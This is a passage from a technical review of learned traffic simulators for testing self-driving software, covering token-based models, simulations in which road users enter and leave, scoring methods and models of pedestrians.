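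Much of the difference between the two cities therefore seems to come from the road layout and the side people drive on, which a driver can learn by practising on a map. The map doesn't show local manners, such as how small a gap people will accept. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play raised the realism score, but adding more made hardly any difference.

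### Do movements resemble words?

If recordings of traffic are scarce, a model might borrow something from text, which is plentiful. Xiao and colleagues tried this with RosettaSim. Their starting point was Zipf's law, a regularity in how often words occur. If words are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is roughly

$$f(r)\propto\frac{1}{r^{s}}$$

with $s$ close to 1, so the most common word appears about twice as often as the second. Xiao and colleagues found that motion tokens in WOMD follow the same kind of curve. A few, such as standing still and cruising, make up most of the data, and sharp turns are rare.

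They argue that a network trained on text is already suited to traffic because motion tokens, like words, follow Zipf's law. But city populations follow Zipf's law too, so the shared pattern is weak evidence that a language model suits traffic. To test the idea, they resampled the motion tokens during training to change the Zipf exponent $s$. When all tokens became equally common ($s=0$), the realism score dropped sharply. A simpler explanation for the drop is that a model trained on data in which sharp turns are as common as cruising learns the wrong probabilities for real traffic. It would do badly whether or not movements resemble words.

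### A language model that reads traffic

The more direct experiment puts a language model, Qwen2.5, inside the simulator, although the system uses no words. The model has half a billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the small SMART. SMART's trained layers first process the scene, and a small network converts their output into Qwen's input format. Another small network turns Qwen's output into probabilities for the next motion tokens.

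In one version, Xiao and colleagues froze Qwen, so that training changed only the small connecting networks. In others, they trained some or all of Qwen as well. They tested each on 2% of the validation set:

| Part of Qwen trained | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.7638 |
| Last layer | 0.7648 |
| Last five layers | 0.7647 |
| Everything | 0.7658 |
| *SMART without Qwen* | *0.7631* |

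The frozen version beat SMART by 0.0007. But SMART's layers had already processed the scene before it reached Qwen, so Qwen only had to pass the information on without degrading it. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained on text can analyze a junction by itself.

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of a bigger network, Xiao and colleagues also trained all of Qwen from random parameters. This version achieved 63% of the gain over SMART that the pretrained Qwen achieved when fully trained. They attribute the remaining 37%, or 0.0010 of the total 0.0027, to pretraining.

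### What 880 scenes can show

Two per cent of the validation set is about 880 scenes. If the standard error of a score on the full set is about 0.0003, it would be about $0.0003\times\sqrt{50}\approx0.0021$ on this sample, because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of sample size. The frozen model's lead is a third of that, and the full gain of 0.0027 is about 1.3 standard errors.

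Part of this error cancels if all the models faced the same scenes. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and $\rho$ the correlation between two models' results scene by scene, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the full gain of 0.0027 to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold, 0.97 for the 0.0010 credited to pretraining, and 0.99 for the frozen model's 0.0007. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible because the models share SMART's layers. The two higher values are harder to reach because each model also draws its own 32 random rollouts for every scene. A second training run from a different random start could also shift the scores, which the formula doesn't account for.

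The 63–37 split is very imprecise, because an error of up to 0.001 in either direction in the randomly initialized model's score could put pretraining's share anywhere from zero to about three-quarters.

Some differences between language models are too large to be noise. Xiao and colleagues compared several on the same share of the validation set, with a single pass of training for the frozen ones:

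| Language model | Frozen | Last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.5425 | – |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.7397 | 0.7646 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.7594 | 0.7650 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.7620 | 0.7637 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7620 | 0.7644 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.7589 | 0.7641 |

Frozen GPT-2 severely degraded the information from SMART's layers, and frozen TinyLlama clearly damaged it. After a single pass, even the best frozen model was slightly below SMART's 0.7631. Pretraining on text therefore does not guarantee a useful starting point.

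Xiao and colleagues suggest that Qwen adapts best because its training covered 29 languages, which could help it treat movement as another language. They also found that Qwen spreads its attention over neighbouring tokens similarly for text and traffic, while the two Llama models do not. But when the last layer was trained, both Llama models scored at least as well as Qwen. All five scores for this setup lie within 0.0013 of each other, so they give no reason to prefer one language model to another, or a larger one to a smaller one.

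The result for RosettaSim as a whole is firmer. On the full test set, it led SMART by 0.0019, several times the standard error assumed above for a set of about that size. But without a language model, UniMM did almost as well as RosettaSim, and TrajTok did better. The comparison also doesn't show whether pretraining helped, because it includes no version of RosettaSim that started from random parameters.

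## Long simulations in which road users enter and leave

RosettaSim scored 0.7833 in eight-second runs for which Xiao and colleagues switched off its ability to add road users. They built the model mainly for longer simulations, in which the list of road users cannot be fixed in advance.

### How a simulated street empties

SMART and CAT-K simulate only the road users present at the start. At 10 metres per second, a tested vehicle travels 80 metres in eight seconds and 300 metres in thirty. As it drives on, it leaves the other road users behind or they turn off, and after it turns into a side street there may be none nearby. In *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation*, Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl (2025) ran both models for 30 seconds and compared the number of road users with that in Waymo's recordings. The count was off by about 12 on average.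 With their own model, InfGen, which adds new road users, it was off by 8.1, and the error grew half as fast.

An empty street is an easy test for a self-driving vehicle, and it leaves out some of the most important events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, because the recording car could not see that pedestrian when the simulation began. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, adds that a simulation must cover a whole trip to test things such as journey time, how well the vehicle picks up and drops off passengers, and how it deals with an approaching emergency vehicle.

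Keeping the original road users nearby also fails. The earlier diffusion model SceneDiffuser assumes that every road user visible now will stay visible. In a 60-second run, its road users could not leave the tested vehicle's surroundings and tended to stop moving.

A long simulation therefore needs a model that determines which road users enter, where they enter and which ones leave. Waymo's nine-second recordings are long enough to train such a model, because road users often appear and disappear in them. However, a road user "appears" in a log when the recording car first detects it, so a model can learn that pedestrians appear beside parked vans. If the tested vehicle is in a different place from the recording car and can see behind the van, the model may create a pedestrian in the vehicle's plain view.

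### InfGen: moving and adding in turn

InfGen extends SMART with three more kinds of token. Position tokens stand for 1,849 grid cells, 3 metres apart, around the tested vehicle. Heading tokens stand for 120 directions, 3 degrees apart. Four control tokens (*keep*, *remove*, *add* and *begin motion*) switch the model between moving the road users it has and changing who is there. Each half-second goes as follows:

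1. The network gives every road user a motion token and either *keep* or *remove*, all in parallel.
2. It then looks at the scene from the tested vehicle's position, taking in the map and the occupied grid cells, and chooses *add* or *begin motion*.
3. If it chooses *add*, it draws a grid cell for the newcomer. It then looks at the scene again from that cell, this time using only the map within 10 metres, and picks a heading. It also predicts the newcomer's size and type.
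4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, taking each newcomer into account when it places the next, until it chooses *begin motion*. The next half-second then starts without the road users marked *remove*.

Suppose a van stays in the scene, a cyclist leaves and a car arrives. The sequence is then the van's movement, the cyclist's movement, *keep*, *remove*, *add*, cell, heading and *begin motion*.

Yang and colleagues derive the control tokens from the logs. A road user gets *add* when it is first visible, *remove* when it is last visible and *keep* in between, even if something briefly hides it. The end of the recording does not count as a removal. Because *keep* is far more common than *remove*, a model could do well in training by never removing anyone, so the team gives each *remove* nine times the weight of a *keep*.

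Learning when to remove road users seems to help. InfGen's overall score on about 2,200 scenes fell from 0.667 to 0.633 when a rule that deletes road users beyond a certain distance replaced the *remove* token.

InfGen sometimes wrongly places new road users on the edge of the road. On complicated road layouts, it can also leave a new car stationary in a driving lane, holding up the traffic behind it. The position and heading tokens don't include a speed, so the model has to infer from the surroundings whether the car was already moving.

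### RosettaSim: newcomers until a stop token

RosettaSim also moves everyone first and adds newcomers afterwards. Xiao and colleagues write the probability of the next scene as

$$p(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,C)=p_{\text{new}}(S_{t+1}\mid \tilde S_{t+1},C)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N_t}p(\tilde s^{\,i}_{t+1}\mid S_t,C)$$

Here $C$ is the map, $N_t$ is the number of road users present, and $\tilde S_{t+1}$ is the scene after they have moved but before new ones arrive. The product means that the existing road users choose their movements independently, as in SMART.

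RosettaSim's language model generates new road users one at a time. Each takes three tokens, for type, grid cell and heading, and each token depends on the ones before it. The type token can be car, pedestrian, cyclist or stop, and stop ends the list. Engineers can make the streets busier or quieter by changing the temperature at which the model samples the type.

Xiao and colleagues say that InfGen adds a whole layout of new road users at once, which makes traffic appear abruptly. But according to Yang and colleagues, InfGen adds them one at a time, each conditioned on the last. Xiao and colleagues' method also adds road users one at a time, so by Yang and colleagues' account the two methods are more alike than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

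RosettaSim removes road users by rule, deleting any who leave the map or move in a physically implausible way, so it cannot learn to remove a car that has disappeared into a garage. Without the rule for leaving the map, the model kept adding road users until the simulation broke down.

The model also stops adding road users for a step if a newcomer would overlap someone. If the chosen cell is within 3 metres of a lane's centre line, the simulator moves the newcomer onto the line to correct for the coarse grid, which can misplace a car by up to 2.1 metres. As described, this rule applies to every type of road user, so in a lane 3.5 metres wide it would move a pedestrian at the kerb, or a parked van, into the middle of the lane. Switching off the overlap rule lowered the combined score only from 0.7346 to 0.7339, and switching off the centring rule as well made no further difference, so the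 score is evidently not very sensitive to where newcomers start.

### Giving newcomers a speed and a past

*SceneStreamer* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) gives new road users a speed as soon as they enter. At each half-second step, the model generates the traffic lights, then the state of each road user, then everyone's movements. For a new road user, it selects a type and then a piece of the map, such as a stretch of lane. It then generates eight numbers one after another: length, width, height, position along and across the lane, heading relative to the lane, and two components of velocity. For road users already in the scene, it fills in their known states.

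Generating these properties in order helps keep them consistent. When Peng and colleagues had the network predict them independently, it often produced impossible combinations, such as a pedestrian in a motorway lane. A measure of the mismatch between generated and recorded road users rose from 0.129 to 0.160 for positions and from 0.074 to 0.117 for sizes.

SceneStreamer uses more memory than SMART because it needs four state tokens and a motion token for each road user every half-second. For 128 road users, that is 640 tokens, compared with SMART's 128. Learning to generate states also made SceneStreamer slightly worse at predicting movements, raising its minADE from 0.87 to 0.93 metres. Its realism score in eight-second runs is 0.7731, below SMART's 0.7814.

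*Apollo World* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Baidu, describes a system in which a token model moves the road users and a separate flow-matching model creates new ones. Each newcomer gets a position, a speed, a destination and six earlier positions, so the token model can continue a movement already under way. Engineers can direct newcomers to chosen lanes, for instance near a blind spot. In training, the flow-matching model has to fill in road users who were hidden from view, newly detected by the sensors or coming in from a side road. The designers want to prevent newcomers from appearing on parts of the road that the tested vehicle's sensors have already shown to be empty.

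When Baidu's generator added vehicles to existing traffic, 2.3% of them overlapped another road user, and 3.9% of the moving vehicles close to a lane faced against the traffic. Some real drivers also face against their lane, for example while overtaking. At these rates, a trip with 200 newly generated moving vehicles would include seven or eight that face the wrong way and four or five that start in a collision. Driving software that has to avoid the generator's mistakes will appear worse in the simulation than it really is.

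In long runs, the tested vehicle can also reach the edge of the map. Waymo's public maps cover only the area around each short recording, and Yang and colleagues found that the tested vehicle often drove off the map within 30 seconds. For SceneDiffuser++, the dataset's creators supplied larger maps, reaching a kilometre from the recorded route. *VectorWorld* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new road as the vehicle drives. When the vehicle nears the edge of the map, the model adds a 64-metre square of lanes and road users in about 6 milliseconds, which allows runs of more than a kilometre. It also gives the new road users a short history, because driver models that expect one tend to produce sudden jerks without it. Since the roads are invented, these runs cannot show how a vehicle would cope with the streets of a particular city.

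### Diffusion: a table with gaps

SceneDiffuser++ is the main alternative to generating newcomers token by token. It stores the scene as a table with a row for each road user and a column for each tenth of a second. Each entry contains a position, heading, size and type, along with a number called validity that indicates whether the road user is present and visible. The diffusion model fills in the whole table at once. A change in validity from 0 to 1 means that a road user has arrived or come out from behind an obstacle, and a change back to 0 means that it has left or become hidden. A second table does the same for traffic lights.

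An absent road user has no correct position, so Tan and colleagues set its missing values to zero and train the network there only to predict validity, meaning whether the road user is present. During generation, they multiply each road user's values by its predicted validity after every round of noise removal, so an entry that is 30% likely to be valid has its values scaled to 30%. Forcing each validity to 0 or 1 during generation made the number of arrivals much less realistic.

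In the model's 60-second test runs, the rule-based IDM drove the tested vehicle. The next table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and recorded traffic (lower is better).

| Traffic model | Number present | Number entering | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.403 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.358 |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.570 | 0.703 | 0.378 | 0.277 |
| SceneDiffuser++ | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.436 | 0.243 |

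SceneDiffuser++ matches arrivals far better than the models that add no road users, but its collision rate is less realistic. In these runs, it generated four seconds of traffic at a time without information about what the tested vehicle would do, so it could place a new road user directly in the vehicle's path.

Replanning more often makes SceneDiffuser++'s collisions more realistic but its arrivals less realistic. In runs where the model also drove the tested vehicle, replanning every second instead of every eight seconds lowered the divergence for collisions from 0.448 to 0.312 but raised the divergence for the number of road users present from 0.278 to 0.346. With frequent replanning, only the newcomers due in the first moments of each plan appear, because the model discards the rest. Token models don't face this trade-off in the same form because they decide on arrivals every half-second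 instead of planning them ahead.

Errors also accumulate over longer runs. When Tan and colleagues extended the simulation from 30 seconds to five minutes, replanning every four seconds, the divergence for the number of road users present rose from 0.253 to 0.402. The distances at which new road users appeared stayed about as realistic, so the model seems to become inaccurate sooner in how many road users it adds than in where it places them.

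### Scoring without a matching log

After 20 seconds, the recorded log has ended and many of the simulated road users were never in it, so WOSAC's realism score no longer applies. Yang and colleagues therefore split each long run into overlapping eight-second windows and compare every road user with statistics for the whole validation set.

This penalises normal driving in unusual scenes. If most recorded cars are waiting or driving slowly in a city, a car travelling at a normal motorway speed of 30 metres per second gets a lower score for speed than one crawling along the same motorway.

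Comparing single values with the whole dataset also rewards a model for always producing the most common value. In about 34% of recorded arrivals, the road user first appears in the outermost of ten distance ranges. SMART and CAT-K can't add road users, so their only counted arrivals are those that drive in across the outer boundary. These fall in the outermost range, and both models score 0.337 for arrival distance. InfGen, which also adds road users closer in, scores 0.317. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a perfect model, with arrivals spread exactly as in the recordings, would score about 0.16.

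Xiao and colleagues handle unusual scenes by comparing each simulated window with recorded scenes that resemble it. A network that an earlier team trained to generate traffic scenes turns each window into two sets of numbers, one for the road users and one for the map. The program finds the recorded windows with the closest numbers and uses those as the reference, so a simulated motorway should be compared mainly with real motorways. To check the search, they gave it short simulations that had started from known recordings. The original recording was among the results about 90% of the time, or 85% when the program searched many more recordings.

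They then tested whether the new measure agrees with WOSAC's. They produced 63 sets of eight-second simulations with SMART and CAT-K, varying the random sampling, and scored each set with WOSAC's standard measure, the new retrieval-based measure, and a comparison with the whole dataset. The correlation with the standard score was 0.83 for the retrieval-based measure and 0.74 for the whole-dataset comparison. For speed and acceleration, simulations with better standard scores tended to score worse on the whole-dataset comparison.

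This evidence supports using retrieval for short runs with the same road users throughout, where the standard score can be used to check it. It doesn't show that the measure works after 20 seconds, when half the road users may have entered since the start. All 63 sets came from two closely related models, neither of which adds road users.

Retrieval can give a model a better score as its simulated streets empty, because the search then finds recordings that also have little traffic. When Xiao and colleagues tried retrieval on the numbers of road users entering and leaving, the scores of SMART and CAT-K rose as their streets emptied. They therefore went back to comparing these numbers with the whole dataset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence so that a model could not improve its score by always giving the most common answer. They left out the distances.

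### Results over 31 seconds

The final score combines behaviour $B$, measured by retrieval, with traffic flow $F$, measured from the numbers entering and leaving:

$$\text{combined score}=\frac{2BF}{B+F}$$

This harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for empty streets with good driving alone. Xiao and colleagues ran four models for 31.1 seconds, including 1.1 seconds of recorded history:

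| Model | Adds road users | Behaviour | Traffic flow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.741 | 0.785 | 0.762 |
| SMART | No | 0.760 | 0.718 | 0.738 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| InfGen | Yes | 0.697 | 0.764 | 0.729 |

RosettaSim has the best traffic flow and combined scores, but SMART and CAT-K, which add no road users, have the best behaviour scores. This is largely because of their collision scores, which are 0.963 for SMART and 0.960 for CAT-K, compared with 0.879 for RosettaSim and 0.846 for InfGen. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to emptier streets, where there are fewer chances to collide. That is probably part of the reason, but they did not compare the models with equal numbers of road users. RosettaSim and InfGen would also score lower on collisions if they placed new road users badly. Giving every model the same new road users and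 comparing only how they move would help separate the two explanations.

RosettaSim's lead over InfGen is less secure than it looks in the table. In a further check of the retrieval method, Xiao and colleagues report that RosettaSim had the lowest behaviour score, at 0.690, compared with 0.702 for InfGen and 0.707 for SMART. It also came last when they searched for similar scenes by comparing raw trajectories. They don't explain why the order differs from the main results. If we combine the 0.702 and 0.690 with the traffic-flow scores in the table, RosettaSim's lead over InfGen shrinks from 0.033 to 0.003. Its lead over SMART hardly changes, because it comes mainly from the traffic-flow scores.

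Xiao and colleagues designed this measure and also built the model that scores best on it. Yang and colleagues did the same with InfGen, which beats SMART and CAT-K on their measure but comes last on Xiao and colleagues' measure. Each team chose which features to count and how to combine them, and the ranking depends on those choices. WOSAC scores every team with the same formula for eight-second runs, but long simulations do not yet have a shared formula.

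## Pedestrians and cyclists

Traffic models represent pedestrians much as they represent cars, as boxes that move a little at each step. But pedestrians move and make decisions differently, and some of the benchmark's features don't apply to them or capture little of their behavior.

### What a box leaves out

Pedestrians can turn on the spot, unlike cars, but they usually set off in the direction they are facing and curve gradually towards their destination, according to the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020). They tend to stop at the edge of a road before crossing, but they can step off the pavement anywhere. They also walk in groups, and three friends are more likely to assert themselves at a crossing than three strangers. Older people cross more slowly and wait for longer gaps in the traffic.

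Drivers judge whether someone is about to cross partly from cues that are missing from the logs. Camara and colleagues recorded encounters at a junction without traffic lights and found that the most informative features included the pedestrian's head direction, hand gestures and position on the pavement. Of these, a box with a heading captures only the position. A person at a kerb watching an approaching car can have the same box as one reading a phone, so a model has to give both the same probability of stepping out. Entrants in Waymo's challenge can use lidar data, which might contain some of these cues, but the token models described here work from boxes.

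Simulators that render camera images have a similar gap. *HABIT* (2025), which presents a benchmark for driving software, notes that pedestrians in existing simulators usually follow fixed paths, and that AirSim, a well-known simulator, has no built-in pedestrians. The benchmark adds gestures by transferring recorded human body movements to pedestrians in the CARLA simulator.

### Social LSTM

Researchers generated pedestrians' paths step by step long before motion tokens were introduced. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of sequence model than the transformer. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model runs a separate LSTM for each person, all with the same parameters.

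To let these networks take account of each other, the model lays a grid around each person $i$ and adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell:

$$H_t^i(m,n)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\mathbf 1_{mn}\big[x_t^j-x_t^i,\;y_t^j-y_t^i\big]\,h_{t-1}^j$$

Here $h_{t-1}^j$ is neighbour $j$'s hidden state, and $\mathbf 1_{mn}$ is 1 if that neighbour stands in cell $(m,n)$ and 0 otherwise. The grid therefore encodes where the neighbours are and how they have been moving. The network uses the grid to predict a normal distribution over the person's next position. At the next step, it takes the predicted position as input for that person and uses it to update the neighbours' grids.

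Alahi and colleagues evaluated the model on five sets of crowd recordings, each time training it on four and testing it on the fifth. The model received 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average errors (lower is better).

| Method | Error along the path | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Social force model | 0.39 | 0.60 |
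| LSTMs that ignore each other | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| LSTMs that know where neighbours are | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Social LSTM | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain came from including the neighbours' positions. Sharing the full hidden states helped mainly in crowds. The social force model, a set of hand-written rules in which a destination attracts each pedestrian and other people repel them, predicted final positions just as well.

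Social LSTM learned from recordings that people who walk together stay together, although no part of the model describes groups. It also predicted that one person would stop to let another pass. Its inputs included no map or vehicles, so it could not learn how people behave at kerbs. It also predicts each person's next position as a single bell curve, which cannot represent someone who will either wait or step out.

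### Pedestrians in traffic transformers

Today's traffic transformers add the map and vehicles and take each road user's class as an input. In Trajeglish, Philion and colleagues supply the class together with the road user's size, position and heading. They use one vocabulary for all classes, whereas SMART has a separate one for each.

A shared token list is coarse for pedestrians. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 12 centimetres in the tenth of a second that each token represents. Trajeglish's tokens are at least 3.5 centimetres apart, so two tokens for walking straight ahead differ in speed by at least 0.35 metres per second, almost a third of walking pace. For a car at 10 metres per second, the same spacing is only 3.5% of its speed. Rolling matching still brings the pedestrian to the right place, but the distance covered varies from one time step to the next.

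*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated drivers through self-play, with a token model as a reference. Its version for all road users has a separate output layer for each class. Without the separate layers, the realism score for pedestrians and cyclists fell from 0.729 to 0.685, and the distance from the log to the closest rollout rose from 2.07 to 3.42 metres. The network is small (about 65,000 parameters in the vehicle version), so a larger one might do better with a shared layer.

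More than half of the scenes in Waymo's dataset include a pedestrian. Pedestrians' share of the training examples could be quite different, because a scene with one pedestrian and thirty cars counts as much toward that figure as one with a crowded crossing. Standard training weights every token equally, so the fewer examples a class has, the less its errors add to the loss.

Philion and colleagues found that Trajeglish needs little history to predict a pedestrian's or cyclist's next movement, whereas its predictions for vehicles kept improving with up to two seconds of history. Pedestrians may still be hard to simulate, because the test covers only the next tenth of a second, when most people keep moving as before. It provides little evidence about whether the model can predict if someone will cross the road three seconds later.

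Philion and colleagues also plotted collision rates for pedestrians separately from vehicles, in scenes where Trajeglish controlled everyone. They compared these rates with those in the recordings, which makes sense because the boxes representing two people walking arm in arm can overlap without an accident. Trajeglish came closer to the recorded rates than simpler versions of the model did, and the researchers report that it reproduced group walking well. One simpler version used other road users' starting positions but not their later movements, so its pedestrians could not adjust to their companions as they walked.

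Chang and colleagues offer a rare breakdown by class of WOSAC's realism score:

| Training method | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| Self-play with a small imitation model as reference | 0.716 | 0.668 |
| SPACeR, with a token model as reference | 0.741 | 0.729 |

According to the paper's text, pedestrians and cyclists score 0.1 lower than vehicles, but in its tables the difference for SPACeR is only about 0.01. The token model improved the score by 0.081 for pedestrians and cyclists and by 0.031 for vehicles. One likely reason for the larger improvement is that the road determines much of how a car has to move, so a model can learn a lot about driving from rewards for reaching a destination and avoiding crashes, but little about how people walk. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps road users close to the reference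 model, the closest rollout for pedestrians and cyclists was on average 12.8 metres from the log. For comparison, a person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers less than 10 metres in the whole simulation.

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths in the vehicle experiment. The second column also combines pedestrians and cyclists, so good results for one group could mask poor results for the other. Chang and colleagues do not break down the results for SMART or CAT-K, whose simulated pedestrians are more relevant to most users of token models.

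### What the realism score misses

According to Waymo, two of WOSAC's ten features, time to collision and running a red light, apply only to vehicles. Together they make up 15% of the score. Cyclists can therefore ride through red lights without affecting the red-light feature. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of a car, the score reflects whether they collided and how close they came, but the pedestrian gets no time-to-collision score.

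The off-road feature applies to pedestrians and has a quarter of the total weight, but it works badly for them. It gives only one yes or no per rollout, so someone who starts on the pavement counts as off the road whether they stay there, use the crossing or walk into traffic. Distance to the road edge is the only map feature that can reflect the difference, and its weight is 0.05. Chang and colleagues argue more broadly that the collision and off-road measures suit vehicles and do not capture whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crossings.

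Averaging over road users can also hide a decline in how realistically pedestrians are simulated. Suppose that eight road users count in a scene, one of them a pedestrian, and that each has a likelihood of 0.4 for speed. If the pedestrian's likelihood drops to 0.2, the geometric mean falls to 0.37. Speed has a weight of 0.05, so the scene's total score falls by less than 0.002. A slight improvement in the cars would cancel this out, and the pedestrian's decline would not be visible on the leaderboard.

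Errors in metres have a similar problem. If a simulated pedestrian stands at the kerb for eight seconds while the real one walked across at 1.2 metres per second, the average error is 4.8 metres. A simulated car that drives at 11.2 metres per second instead of 10 has the same average error over the same time. The car's extra speed would hardly matter in most tests, but a test could depend on the pedestrian crossing.

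### A cognitive pedestrian meets Autoware

Another approach is to build a pedestrian model from theories of how people perceive traffic and decide when to cross, then test it against experiments with real pedestrians. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) use such a model to test Autoware, an open-source driving system that includes perception, planning and control.

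Their pedestrian model, from the earlier COMMOTIONS project, combines models of the senses, decision-making and movement. Different settings represent different individuals, and chance makes the same individual behave differently from one run to the next. For comparison, the researchers used CARLA's standard walker, which receives a destination and a maximum speed, follows a path through the simulator's map and makes simple movements to avoid things nearby. It does not predict where vehicles are going or decide when it is safe to cross.

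The test took place at a zebra crossing without signals. A car approached at 30 kilometres per hour, and the pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would need 3.3 seconds to reach the middle of the car's lane from there. Each pedestrian faced both Autoware and CARLA's own rule-based driver, with 20 runs for every combination of pedestrian, driver and arrival time. For the cognitive model, the 20 runs were four attempts by each of five individuals.

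The cognitive pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs when the car was 6 seconds away and in nearly all runs when it was 18 seconds away. Real pedestrians also cross more often when they have more time. CARLA's walker showed no clear trend, and it often crossed first even at 6 seconds when it faced CARLA's driver. The cognitive pedestrian had no collisions with either driver, but the walker had several, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds.

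Braking changed the most. With CARLA's driver and CARLA's walker, the car braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in more than 80% of runs at an arrival time of 6 seconds. With the cognitive pedestrian, it did so in fewer than 20% of runs at every arrival time. Autoware hardly ever braked that hard, so the 80% figure does not apply to it.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues interpret the car's smoother braking as more human-like. A simpler explanation is that the cognitive pedestrian usually let the car pass when time was short, so the car needed to brake less. The collision result is also uncertain, because with no collisions in 20 runs at each arrival time, the true rate at any one of them could be as high as 14%. CARLA also couldn't place its walker exactly at the chosen starting point, which could explain some of the differences at short arrival times.

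### Risky people without suicidal ones

A pedestrian who always behaves safely is of little use for finding faults, so Wang, Dogar and colleagues created 100 simulated individuals and searched for the arrival time that brought each closest to a collision with CARLA's driver. They measured the time between one road user passing the point where the paths cross and the other reaching it. This fell below 1.5 seconds for eight of the 100, usually when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, but even these eight did not have such close encounters every time.

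The researchers then used these eight cases to tune the distance at which CARLA's driver starts an emergency stop. They repeated the tuning with random cases from the cognitive model and with a rule-based jaywalker that may dash out, freeze or turn back. They tested each resulting distance on the 100 individuals, using the arrival times from the search.

| Braking distance | Smallest gap (s) | Runs with hard braking | Average delay to the car (s) |
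|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 | 83% | 0.12 |
| Tuned on risky cases | 1.80 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Tuned on random cases | 1.23 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 1.62 | 38% | 0.25 |

Tuning on the jaywalker also kept every gap above 1.5 seconds, but it led to much more hard braking and a longer delay. The evidence for the risky cases is weaker than it appears in the table, because the eight used for tuning were also among the 100 used for testing. Although all the delays are short, the experiment illustrates the risk that software tuned against absurd pedestrians may become too cautious around normal ones.

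### Learning to cross with limited senses

The tests of the cognitive pedestrian described so far involved only one crossing and one car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) covers several lanes and continuous traffic. Reinforcement learning produces the pedestrian's behaviour, within limits on what it can perceive and do, without written rules for when to cross.

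The pedestrian perceives at most two approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. It estimates their distances with random errors and works out their speeds from these estimates. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and any change of movement begins about 0.35 seconds later. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit. There are smaller penalties for waiting, running and coming within 3 metres of a vehicle.

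The researchers compared the trained pedestrian model with ten phenomena from studies of real people. By their count, no earlier model covers more than four. The simulated pedestrian hesitates more in heavy traffic and accepts a gap more readily when the approaching vehicle will take longer to arrive. If two vehicles would take equally long to arrive, it is more willing to cross in front of the faster one, which is farther away. It starts crossing sooner when a yielding vehicle approaches slowly or stops well short of the crossing. Once in the road, it may retreat, run or step back. It tends to cross in one go in light traffic and lane by lane in heavy traffic.

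Some of the ten results are weaker than others. One-stage and lane-by-lane crossing come from the same measurement, so they are not independent results. Running increased so little with traffic density that chance could explain the increase. To test impatience, the researchers offered the same gap repeatedly and plotted the share of runs in which the pedestrian had accepted it so far. That share would rise over time even if the pedestrian were equally likely to accept the gap on every attempt. A better test would measure whether pedestrians who are still waiting become more likely to accept the next gap.

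Wang, Ebel and colleagues' pedestrian crossed safely in 82.3% of 10,000 attempts, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. Vehicles hit CARLA's walker in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts in the same traffic. Their pedestrian had an advantage over the walker because it had been trained in that traffic.

One in 13 crossings still ended in a collision, far more than on real streets. This is probably partly because the researchers set CARLA's vehicles not to give way to pedestrians during training, so that the simulated pedestrian couldn't rely on them to stop. The pedestrian also can't detect traffic lights and may cross against them. On an unfamiliar map, the collision rate rose to 9.5%, and further training on that map reduced it to 8.2%.

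### Whole scenes or single crossings

Token models can move everyone in a scene at once, including cyclists and groups of pedestrians, on any map in the right format. But crashes and near misses are scarce in the recordings used to train them, so the models have few examples of what a pedestrian on a crossing would do if the tested vehicle failed to stop.

Designers can train a theory-based pedestrian on such situations thousands of times in simulation, and can trace a retreat to late perception or a penalty in the reward. However, it covers a much narrower range of behaviour. The pedestrian in the model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues can only move forwards or backwards along a marked crossing. It has no companions, doesn't look at drivers and can't step off the pavement halfway down the street. Its designers also chose the rewards by hand and compared it with people mainly on the direction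 of each effect, so it could match every trend and still cross too early or too late.

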